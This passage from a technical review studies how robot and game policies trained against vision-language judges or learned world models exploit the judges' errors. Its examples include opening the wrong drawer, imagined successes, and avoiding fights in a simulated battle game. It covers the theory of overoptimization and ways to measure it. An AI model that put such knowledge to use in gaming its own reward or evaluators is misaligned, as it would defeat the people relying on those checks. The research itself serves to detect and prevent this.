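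| Strength (1/β) | Successes, all wrong-object failures at 0.60 | Wrong-object failures, all at 0.60 | Successes, wrong-object failures split 0.90/0.30 | Wrong-object failures, split 0.90/0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 46% | 29% | 38% | 42% |
| 10 | 67% | 31% | 18% | 82% |
| 20 | 78% | 22% | 2% | 98% |

The two versions look alike at first, because weak optimization responds only to average scores. Strong optimization responds to the highest scores. In the first version, successes get the highest scores, so the success rate keeps climbing. Wrong-object failures peak at about 32%, when the average score of all rollouts reaches 0.60, and then decline. In the second version, failures get the highest scores, so success peaks at about 38% and then falls to 2%, while the average score climbs from 0.35 to 0.90.

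Luo and colleagues describe these as two regimes of the same process, and they observed both in simulated robots. In the more familiar regime, true success rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and called it overoptimization. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used one reward model as the "gold" standard, trained others to imitate it, and tracked the gold score as they optimized against the imitations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes their result as a gold score that rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines.

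Someone who monitors true success would notice that decline. In the other regime, true success rises throughout, and only someone who counts wrong-object failures separately would see them increase.

A high-scoring failure does not need to be common at the start. If it scores above successes, it overtakes them once 1/β exceeds

log(starting share of successes / starting share of the failure) / (difference in score)

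In the second version, failures scoring 0.90 begin at 7.5% and overtake successes at a 1/β of about 3.9. If they began at 0.1%, they would overtake at about 21. Making the failure 75 times rarer therefore allows only about five times as much optimization before failures overtake successes. Shapira and colleagues similarly point out that, in language models, a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction that the averages predict.

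### Why a high AUROC can hide the problem

Researchers often summarize a judge by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. In the first version of the example, every success outscores every failure, so the AUROC is 1.0, yet wrong-object failures still grow from 15% to 23% at 1/β = 2. The AUROC only compares failures with successes, but whether a type of failure becomes more common depends on how its score compares with the scores of everything it can replace, including worse failures.

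In the second version, half of the wrong-object failures outscore every success, yet the AUROC is still 0.91. If the judge passed everything scoring above 0.5, it would accept every success and reject more than 90% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. Such a judge would look nearly ideal for training under the constant-error calculation. But strong optimization with the raw scores as the reward ends at 2% success.

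The figures look good because most failures are easy to recognize. Luo and colleagues show that the AUROC for successes against all failures is exactly a weighted average of the AUROCs against each type of failure. The weights are each type's share of the failures:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, which is 15/80, or 0.1875, in the example. Suppose the judge's scores overlap, as real ones do, so that it barely separates successes from wrong-object failures (AUROC 0.54) but separates them well from other failures (AUROC 0.92). Its overall AUROC is then 0.1875 × 0.54 + 0.8125 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Luo and colleagues measured almost the same values for a real judge on one policy's rollouts: 0.539 and 0.914, which combine to 0.850.

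A judge could score every wrong-object failure above every success and still have an overall AUROC of about 0.75 here. This figure also depends on the mix of failures, so the same judge gets a higher AUROC when a clumsier starting policy produces more obvious failures.

### Rewards without an upper limit

Because the scores in the example lie between 0 and 1, a KL penalty limits how much training can raise the average score. If the trained policy is within a KL divergence of d from the starting policy, Pinsker's inequality implies that its average score can rise by at most √(d/2). The same limit applies to the rise in the share of any type of failure. A strict enough penalty therefore prevents all large changes, including improvements.

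That guarantee no longer holds if the reward has no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true value of the behavior plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, even though their true value is no higher than the starting policy's. The proof assumes that the true value is not heavy-tailed.

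For example, suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and a new policy raises that probability to 1/t.

1. Each such event is worth at least t, so the average reward rises by roughly 1 or more, however large t is.
2. The KL divergence is roughly log(t)/t. That is less than 0.01 for t = 1,000 and less than 0.0001 for t = 1,000,000.
3. Only about one rollout in t is different, so the true value of the policy's behavior hardly changes.

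The new policy gets a real gain in reward with almost no penalty. If the starting probability had a light tail instead, such as e^(−t), the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 1 for any large t, and the penalty would no longer be negligible.

Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. They also checked two open reward models for language for heavy tails, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. In one of the models, an automated search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. A policy that used the search's best text in 1% of its answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

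A bounded reward rules out this failure, and most robot judges return bounded scores. But the training program can turn a bounded score into an unbounded reward, for instance by rewarding the logarithm of the odds that the attempt succeeded.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. They doubt that the error is independent in practice, and suggest that this lack of independence is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true performance decline even though reward models seem to have light tails.

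When a judge scores success, its errors can practically never be independent of the true outcome. If a success has a true value of 1, a failure has a true value of 0, and the judge's score lies between them, only failures can be overrated, so searching for overrated rollouts means searching for failures.

### What the formula leaves out

The exponential formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but not how training gets there. It assumes that each rollout's frequency can change independently of the others. In a neural network, an update that makes one movement more likely also affects similar movements.

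In the "python" experiment, correct answers almost vanished, although the altered checker still gave every one the maximum reward. According to the formula, they should never have become less common. Writing fake programs was apparently easy to learn and displaced the careful arithmetic, even though the arithmetic received the same reward when it was correct.

The formula also leaves out exploration. It includes every rollout that the starting policy could produce, however unlikely, but training can reward only rollouts that occur. If a mistake that fools the judge happens once in 10,000 rollouts, and that frequency stays the same, a run of 5,040 rollouts has about a 40% chance of encountering it. Identical set-ups can therefore end differently. In Li's experiments, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, a language model trained against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs on a set of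 mathematics problems. In most of the collapsed runs, the model ended up submitting empty answers that the judge accepted.

Under the formula, a rollout that starts with zero probability also stays at zero, whatever its score. Rad and colleagues find the same limit in their analysis: training only redistributes probability among existing kinds of solution. Real fine-tuning can produce new kinds, because small changes to a robot's movements add up to movements it never made before.

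Luo and colleagues compared the formula with real training by reweighting 512 rollouts from a starting policy, with 1/β set to match the increase in reward from training. For one judge, the formula predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 percentage points, and in training they rose by 10.2. For a reward based on a classifier trained to recognize success, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, about twice the measured 16. Both predictions were in the right direction but only roughly the right size.

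New behavior is harder to account for, because nobody can score a rollout before it happens. For example, if the starting policy never sets a peg down beside its hole, reweighting its rollouts cannot show that training might teach it to do so.

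## What policies did when trained against vision-language judges

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, with a VLM as the only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. In other experiments, policies improved at their tasks, but some also learned to fail in a way that the judge scored highly. All of these judges assessed what the policy had already done, either a finished attempt or the part completed so far.

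### Reward without success

The judge in the nut experiment was Qwen3-VL 8B, an open general-purpose model with no special training for the job. After every time step, it received the task instruction and frames from the attempt so far, then output 1 for complete or 0 for incomplete. The simulator tracked true success separately. Over five runs with different random seeds, the policy learned to get a high reward from the judge while true success stayed at zero.

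The judge often reported success too early, sometimes while the arm was still picking up the nut. Because the judge scored every step, a policy could stay in a position that triggered a mistaken reward and collect that reward many times in one attempt. The task was learnable. When the simulator rewarded true success at the end of each attempt, policies of the same kind reached peak success rates of about 60% to 80% on a set of four tasks that included this one.

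Gumbsch and colleagues chose step-by-step scoring to make the effect easy to see, and they consider it too slow for real robots. In their main experiments, the judge gave one verdict at the end of each attempt. Policies trained on these verdicts sometimes solved some of the four tasks, but far less often than policies trained on true success.

On another of their simulated tasks, moving a can, the judge scored well before training. The team tested it on clips cut from three successful demonstrations. It passed every clip in which the can was in place and 26.1% of those in which it was not, for a balanced accuracy of 87%, higher than any judge's mean score on FailBench. The policy still struggled to learn the task, whereas random errors should only have slowed training somewhat.

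The errors were probably systematic, because the judge tended to mark the stages just before completion as successful, and those are easier to reach than the goal. Policies did better after the team reworded the instruction to reduce false positives, even though the judge then missed more successes.

### False positives and false negatives

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, had already argued that false positives harm training more than false negatives. They used an older type of judge, which converts the agent's recent frames and the instruction into two vectors rather than writing an answer. The reward depends on the vectors' cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction.

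The team trained agents with PPO in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the grid world Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The table shows the game scores after training. Pixl2R and ELLM- are the two VLM rewards, and DEIR, which uses no VLM, is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
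|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents did worse with either VLM reward than with no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the VLM rewards made little difference to the score. Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received these rewards and found them across large parts of the game world. Agents were rewarded for falling off cliffs, and they tended to settle for the easiest rewarded action, such as moving in a certain direction, over harder actions that needed good timing.

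The judges also missed many successes, especially in Minigrid, so these results do not isolate the effect of false positives. Huang and colleagues therefore built an artificial judge from the game's internal state and added one kind of error at a time. One version withheld a set percentage of the rewards for real subgoals, and the other gave a one-off reward, a tenth the size of a real one, in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missed rewards did.

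That comparison is uneven because a game normally has far more irrelevant states than subgoals, so the same percentage produces more false positives than false negatives. Early in real training, most attempts fail, so the judge similarly has many more chances to pass a failure than to reject a success.

In its theoretical argument, the team treats the judge's reward as an estimate of future reward. If the estimate is never too high, there is a limit to how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. False negatives only lower the estimate, so the limit still holds, but a single false positive can break it. This proves that false positives can remove the guarantee, but not that they always do more damage than false negatives.

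In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, random false positives were only slightly worse than random false negatives. The difference probably becomes large when a policy can learn to trigger false positives, as it could in these games.

### The wrong drawer

A policy can learn to exploit its judge even as its success rate rises. Luo and colleagues designed CriticHack to detect this by counting different kinds of failure separately. In its main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. If the arm fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure.

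The policy is a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. It first learned from demonstrations, and PPO then adjusted all 252 million parameters of the part that generates movements. In some runs, the reward was the success probability that a VLM judge called Robometer gave for the last of eight frames. In others, it was RoboReward 8B's grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but their reward was how far the middle drawer actually opened.

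The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the average changes after training, in percentage points. The margins of error are about 3 to 5 points.

| Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True drawer opening (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |

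Wrong-object failures rose in every Robometer run, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. In the control runs, the change ranged from -0.4 to +4.1 points. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results. The policies moved about equally far from their starting behavior with either reward, so the extra failures came from what the judge rewarded rather than from a larger change in the policy.

The success rate rose from about 17% to 27%, but this alone did not show that Robometer was working, and part of the improvement was itself flawed. Across all eight Robometer runs, about half of the added successes were attempts that opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one out by more than 20 mm, compared with about a quarter in the control runs.

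Robometer scored both successes and wrong-object failures far above average for the starting policy, so the reweighting formula predicts that both will become more common, as they did. The mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures, and 0.32 for all attempts. Robometer's overall AUROC of 0.850 didn't show that wrong-object failures would increase, but its AUROC for distinguishing them from successes was only 0.539.

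Luo and colleagues also tracked individual test attempts in a second set of runs, which started from a different policy already trained with both judges. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Across the five runs, of the attempts that had previously failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training therefore mostly turned clumsy attempts into competent ones, though some of these opened the wrong drawer.

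To test whether Robometer used the drawer's name, the team rescored 3,584 recordings with different instructions. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than wrong-object failures (0.60). Under "pick up the cup", the average score for every outcome fell below 0.02. Robometer evidently distinguished between kinds of task, but not between the drawers named in the instruction. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake.

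### The same judge with the cubes swapped

CriticHack's second task is to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. Half of the demonstrations for the starting policy stacked the decoy, and the policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Robometer was also sensitive to position. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was.

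With the near-red decoy in the second position, three training runs against Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69%, while three runs rewarded for true success eliminated them. The team then swapped the cubes, so the target stood in the position Robometer scored higher. Training against Robometer then reduced wrong-object failures from 18% to zero. These failures also disappeared in a third arrangement, which had the target in the first position but used both near-red and blue decoys in training. Success reached 88% in one of the last two arrangements and 84% in the other.

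Luo and colleagues had predicted all three results from the scores Robometer gave the starting policy's attempts. The judge, robot and instruction were the same each time, yet training made a failure more than three times as frequent in one arrangement and eliminated it in another. Training against a judge that produces a good policy in one scene may therefore produce a bad one after a small change to the scene.

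### When true success falls

In the drawer and stacking runs above, training adjusted the whole movement generator. Luo and colleagues also ran a simpler version in which they froze the policy and trained only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise patterns as the policy's starting point. The selector can quickly learn to pick mostly the few highest-scoring patterns.

Five such runs used Robometer on the drawer task. Their test sets add up to 224 attempts for each reward:

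| Selector | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43 | 41 |
| Trained on Robometer | 15 | 187 |
| Trained on the true outcome | 173 | 10 |

Success clearly fell in three of the five runs, and wrong-object failures clearly rose in all five, while Robometer's average score roughly doubled. A score that rises as success falls is the classic form of overoptimization. The pattern also fits the second set of drawer runs, which used the same underlying policy. In those runs, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher than successes on average, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

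This did not happen with every combination of judge and task. Of 20 selector runs across both tasks, 11 made wrong-object failures more common. LIV, an older model that scores how well the final frame matches the instruction, caused no clear increase in six drawer runs. In all four of its stacking runs, it increased wrong-object failures with the blue decoy but not with the near-red one. Two of Robometer's five stacking runs increased these failures with the near-red decoy, and none did with the blue one.

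### The trained policies on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran some of the drawer policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet and cameras that matched the simulation. The arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 6 cm. Each condition had 120 trials. If a condition involved training, its trials were split equally among three separately trained policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
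|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for the control policies. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 percentage points in wrong-object failures (95% interval about 4 to 25), a comparison the team had chosen before the first trial. The difference in success between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

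These trials show that the learned behavior carried over from simulation to a real robot. They are less direct evidence about training on real recordings, since all the training took place in simulation. However, Robometer made the same error on the real videos, where it gave the policy before reinforcement learning an average score of 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.34 for successes.

The tasks also made wrong-object failures unusually easy. One drawer was already partly open, and half of the stacking demonstrations used the decoy. The same judges would probably cause fewer of these failures in a scene with no convenient alternative object, though they might reward other kinds of failure.

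### Robometer's own training recipe

According to Luo and colleagues, Robometer's developers had reported that a competing judge, RoboReward, gives high scores to attempts on the wrong object, and that these false positives reinforce the wrong behavior during training. The developers meant Robometer to be a better judge and published a recipe for training a policy with it.

The recipe subtracts 1 point per time step from the policy's reward and adds Robometer's estimate of progress, which lies between 0 and 1. Once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6, the attempt ends and the penalties stop. A policy therefore gets a higher total reward by getting that probability above 0.6 sooner.

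On 4,464 recorded drawer attempts, this test detected success in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. It also triggered earlier on the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore usually incurred a smaller penalty than opening the right one.

Luo and colleagues ran the recipe three times, starting each time from the main drawer policy. They let each attempt continue to its full length and used the early stop only when calculating the reward. Success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points, close to the result with RoboReward 8B. Adding progress estimates and a time penalty did not fix the judge's errors about which drawer to open.

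### Training that improved policies

In the real-robot experiment by Lee and colleagues described earlier, training with rewards from RoboReward 8B greatly improved both the drawer policy and the toy-monkey policy. In 20 trials each, policies trained with human rewards had only two more successes on the drawer task and five more on the monkey task. The improvements over the starting policy are too large for any plausible margin of error to explain.

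The policy also had far fewer attempts in which to find the judge's errors than in CriticHack. Each run lasted 6,000 time steps, with at most 70 per attempt, which gives about 86 attempts if all ran to full length. A main CriticHack run had 5,040. Like CriticHack's selector, the training method changed only the noise fed into a fixed diffusion policy, which limits how much new behavior can emerge.

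Lee and colleagues also tested in simulation whether more accurate judges are more useful for training policies. They took the untrained model and versions of one judge from different stages of its training, and measured each version's error on held-out recordings. They then trained policies against each version on three tasks. More accurate judges produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

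This result supports using offline accuracy as a first filter. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because a barely trained judge is worse than a fully trained one in almost every respect. The experiment does not compare judges with similar accuracy but different kinds of error, the case in which CriticHack found the problem.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained their own judges, using the order of frames in place of labels and treating later frames of a successful recording as closer to the goal. One judge estimates progress from a single frame, another decides whether the task is complete, and a third compares two frames. They used these and several other judges to train a policy on simulated manipulation tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark. Each judge scored the scene every ten steps, and the policy kept receiving that score until the next one.

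| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 55.6% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress judge | 58.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' completion judge | 57.0% |
| Wu and colleagues' comparison judge | 56.6% |
| All three of their judges added together | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, asked about completion | 57.6% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, asked about progress | 54.4% |
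| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, asked to compare frames | 53.3% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

The best VLM reward worked nearly as well as the simulator's reward, while five of the ten VLM rewards left the policy below its starting point. All of these differences are small. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and repeated tests of the same policy typically varied by 1 to 3 points. Training runs can vary more than that; in CriticHack, five control runs with the same reward differed by up to 5.9 points in how much success improved. Repeating the training could easily change the order of the middle rows.

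This was also a fairly weak test of exploitation. Even training with the simulator's reward added only five points, and a policy that changes little has less chance to find a judge's errors.

Wu and colleagues checked whether their judges became less reliable on the trained policies, which would suggest that the policies had learned to fool them. They compared the judges' scores with the simulator's signals on 80 attempts. From the starting policy's attempts to the trained policy's, the AUROC rose from 0.874 to 0.950 for the progress judge and from 0.660 to 0.795 for the completion judge.

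This is better evidence against widespread exploitation than the success rates are, but it does not rule out a specific error, which can be present even when AUROC is high. Wu and colleagues attribute the change to the mix of outcomes, since the trained policies reached advanced and successful states more often.

### Choosing which attempts to imitate

Wu and colleagues used a method on real robots that optimizes less strongly against the judge. They collected 60 attempts per task from the starting policy and had a judge score them. They then duplicated the high-scoring attempts, cut others off shortly after their point of greatest progress, discarded the rest, and trained the policy to imitate what remained. The judge's scores shaped the training data only once, so training could not repeatedly push the policy toward the judge's errors. The table gives successes out of 60 trials.

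| Task | Starting policy | Data scored by Qwen3-VL 8B | Data scored by the progress judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The specialized judge improved all four policies. The general-purpose model produced the best result on the tissue task but more than halved success at opening a drawer. Both judges scored the same recordings with the same instructions, so the difference came from which attempts they rated highly. A judge can therefore damage a policy without repeated optimization by giving high scores to the wrong examples. The success counts do not show whether the drawer policy learned a particular failure or just became less reliable.

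### RoboReward in four studies

Four of these studies used RoboReward 8B as the training reward, with very different results. The last column gives the result when a human or simulator provided the reward.

| Study and task | Success before training | After training on RoboReward 8B | After training on a true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, real drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues, real toy and towel | 5% | 50% | 75% |
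| Luo and colleagues, simulated drawer | 17% | 23% | 31% |
| Wu and colleagues, simulated manipulation | 56% | 53% | 61% |
| Gumbsch and colleagues, four simulated tasks | Not comparable | About 0% | 60% to 80% at the peak |

The judge's familiarity with the images may explain part of this. RoboReward was trained on real-robot recordings, including a collection related to the one used to train the starting policy in the study by Lee and colleagues. The other three studies used simulated images. The training methods also differed. Wu and colleagues used the judge's scores throughout each attempt, although it was designed to grade whole attempts. Gumbsch and colleagues used the grade as a fractional reward, so a failed attempt could still earn partial credit.

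The real-robot result is good evidence that RoboReward can train a policy in conditions similar to its training data, but it may not hold on a new robot or in a new simulator.

### What a success rate leaves out

The studies with positive results did not count the failures that would reveal the kind of exploitation CriticHack found. Lee and colleagues report only success rates, and Wu and colleagues report both success rates and overall agreement with the simulator. If a policy in either study had handled the wrong object more often while succeeding more often, the published figures would still show an improvement.

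The scene also limits how a policy can exploit the judge. The drawer task used by Lee and colleagues seems to have had only one drawer, so the robot could not open the wrong one. The policy might still have learned to stop in a position that looked like success, which would appear in their figures as an ordinary failure.

In their weakest result, the policy barely improved on the monkey task when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 supplied the reward. The judge may have scored so inconsistently that the policy learned almost nothing. Or the policy may have learned to hold the toy above the towel, a failure that this judge gave full marks in at least one recording. In the first case, the judge's average score would stay roughly flat, and in the second it would climb. Reporting that score next to true success would help separate the two explanations, and counting the attempts that ended with the toy in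 the air would settle which is correct.

These results don't show that the improved policies were exploiting their judges. A real increase in success rate from 10% to 80% leaves little room for any kind of failure to become common. Exploitation is a greater concern for policies that still fail often, such as the Franka policies trained on Robometer, which failed in more than 80% of trials. Nearly a third of those failures involved the wrong drawer, up from about a tenth before training.

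### No training runs on prospective verdicts

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on rewards from a VLM that judges proposed actions before the robot carries them out. Such a policy could plausibly exploit the errors about reach and missing preconditions described earlier, but the evidence from retrospective judges supports this only by analogy.

Exploitation might also be harder to notice in such a system. In every experiment above, the robot or simulator carried out the policy's actions, so the researchers could compare the judge's verdict with what happened. If a policy were trained only on verdicts about proposed actions, researchers would have no outcomes to compare unless they also carried out a sample of the actions the judge approved.

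## When the judge is a world model that imagines the outcome

Several teams do train policies on verdicts given before the robot acts. A world model generates a video of the attempt and a second model scores it, rather than a VLM judging directly whether the proposed action can work. Although the combined verdict is prospective, the scoring model does the same job as the retrospective judges above. Nobody has to reset a scene or repair a robot after an imagined attempt, but the policy can now exploit the errors of two models.

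### How the errors stack

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a robot policy with the following loop:

1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, and proposes a short sequence of actions.
2. The world model generates the frames that it predicts will follow.
3. The policy treats the latest imagined frame as the current scene and proposes its next actions. This continues for up to 40 steps.
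4. GPT-4o looks at the finished video and answers 1 for success or 0 for failure.
5. GRPO updates the policy, which then produces new attempts.

The scorer can be a small image classifier instead of a VLM. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mainly used one that decides whether a predicted frame shows a completed task. When a VLM graded progress instead, the policy learned faster at first but ended up about as good, and generating the rollouts took about three times as long.

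Either the world model or the VLM can cause a failure to be rewarded. The world model may show a cup rising with the gripper even though the fingers closed beside it, so the VLM rewards a failure despite reading the video correctly. Or the world model may correctly show the cup staying on the table, but the VLM may misread the scene, as VLMs do with real video. Checking the VLM's verdicts against the imagined videos would reveal only the VLM's errors.

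A short calculation shows how the two errors combine. Suppose the world model shows success for a share a of the attempts that would really succeed, and for a share b of those that would really fail. The VLM passes a share t of the videos that show success and a share f of those that show failure. If its verdict depends only on what the video shows, the chance of a reward is

f + (t − f) × a for a real success, and f + (t − f) × b for a real failure.

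The difference is (t − f) × (a − b). Each factor is Youden's index J for one stage, so the combined judge's J is the product of the two, and two stages with a J of 0.5 make a judge with a J of only 0.25.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures both stages on real-robot tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts. The team replayed the recorded actions from 50 short clips in a world model they had fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. The world model showed success for 28 of the 30 real successes but also for 11 of the 20 real failures, a J of 0.38. On a separate set of 40 attempts, the team's VLM judge passed 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, a J of 0.24. If the errors were independent, the two stages combined would reward 67% of successes and 58% of failures, a J of only 0.09.

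In practice, neither model's errors are likely to be random, so a policy could learn to trigger either kind.

### An early case in a video game

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the problem in *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent to dodge fireballs entirely inside a learned model of a level of the video game Doom. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived. With the model's randomness turned down, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the actual game, fewer than the 210 steps of random play.

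Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that a trick that worked once would often fail the next time. Training in this harder imagined game produced a better agent, which at the best setting survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the actual game. The experiment used no VLM, since the learned model itself predicted when the agent died.

### Optimism before training

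Robot world models can overpredict success even before any policy trains against them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World Models Dream of Success* using LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with several suites of manipulation tasks. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations from a certain point on, for instance by loosening the grip, tilting the wrist or releasing the object early. They then ran every altered sequence in the simulator to check whether it failed.

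On the LIBERO-Goal suite, this produced 484 verified failures. The team gave them to Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses actions and also predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. The value was above 0.5 for 79% of the failures. It averaged 0.603 for successful actions and 0.601 for failing ones, and its AUROC for separating the two was 0.497, no better than chance.

The same network completed 98.4% of the suite's tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a network can control well and still judge other actions poorly. Xu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the case where the training data contain just one action π(x) for each situation x. For any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores it and fits the data equally well. The network can therefore fit the data without learning what a different action would do. This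 proves that a network could ignore the action, but not that Cosmos Policy does.

The team found a similar bias on a real robot arm with Ctrl-World, a world model that generates video. They adapted the model to the scene using only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 verified failures at moving a cup, its prediction was then closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure, as measured by the distance between compressed images. This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. On another set of 15 failures, 13 predictions qualified as successes by this measure, compared with 8 by majority vote of three human raters.

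### When imagined success is too low

Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They ran the same policy from the same starting images on a real two-armed robot and in two world models, Ctrl-World and their own PiL-World. They had trained PiL-World on both successful and failed attempts.

| Task | Real success | Imagined in PiL-World | Imagined in Ctrl-World |
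|---|---|---|---|
| Sort cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stack bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stack blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Both models underestimated the policy on every task, Ctrl-World by an average of 63 percentage points and PiL-World by 12.

Ctrl-World thus seems optimistic in one study and extremely pessimistic in the other. Rollout length probably explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues predicted only a short stretch around the altered action, which was 16 frames in the simulated version of their test. Ma and colleagues ran the policy and the world model in a loop for a whole subtask, with each taking the other's output as input. On average, human annotators saw the first obvious error less than halfway through Ctrl-World's videos. Such errors can make the task impossible to complete, for example when a block the policy needs to stack melts into the table.

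The two studies also measured different things. A world model is too optimistic when it imagines success for an attempt that really fails. Most real attempts at sorting cubes and stacking bowls succeeded, so those tasks mostly tested whether the models were too pessimistic. A close match between real and imagined success rates can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model imagines ten real failures as successes and ten real successes as failures, its overall success rate is exactly right, but a policy could still exploit the ten false successes.

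### Imagined progress without real progress

Jiang and colleagues describe how such errors mislead training. A world model may generate a plausible video in which the robot grasps an object that it would miss in reality, which they call a hallucinated success. They say the problem grows within a rollout because the world model builds each prediction on its own earlier frames, so small errors accumulate. It also grows over the course of training, as the policy changes and its actions become less like those in the world model's training data.

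Their training curves on LIBERO show the second effect. The success rate inside the world model kept rising, while the true success rate, measured in the LIBERO simulator, lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the team updated the world model with new recordings from the improved policy. The policy was still improving before the update, so the world model exaggerated its progress, but the policy did not collapse.

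A full collapse occurred in a video game when Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy to control five heroes in a five-against-five battle. The experiment involved no robot, video or VLM. The world model predicted the position, health and other properties of 206 units, and the reward was a reweighted version of the game's own. The policy learned only from imagined games, but Kieto tested it in real games after every update.

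In two long training runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. Kieto had to reset the runs nine times in total. In the imagined games, the policy appeared to improve steadily. During the collapse in one run, imagined reward had a correlation of 0.23 with real wins, and no other measurement from inside the model correlated much better. By contrast, kills and deaths in real games had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with real wins.

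The policy learned to avoid fights because the world model overstated the experience points that heroes earn from safe play and the reward penalized dying. This strategy scored well in the imagined games, but with it the real games ran long and the policy did not win them.

Kieto had been retraining the world model on the policy's latest games throughout both runs, so fresh data alone did not prevent the collapse. In tests of one run each, removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and adding a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games so far prevented it. With both changes, the policy went on to win 70.2% of 600 new games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the game's built-in opponent also won none from that side when it played against itself.

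The KL penalty kept the policy close to a reference version, and it worked because real games determined which version that was. Kieto used about 46,000 real games in all, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. Few robot laboratories could run that many tests.

### A large gain on a real robot

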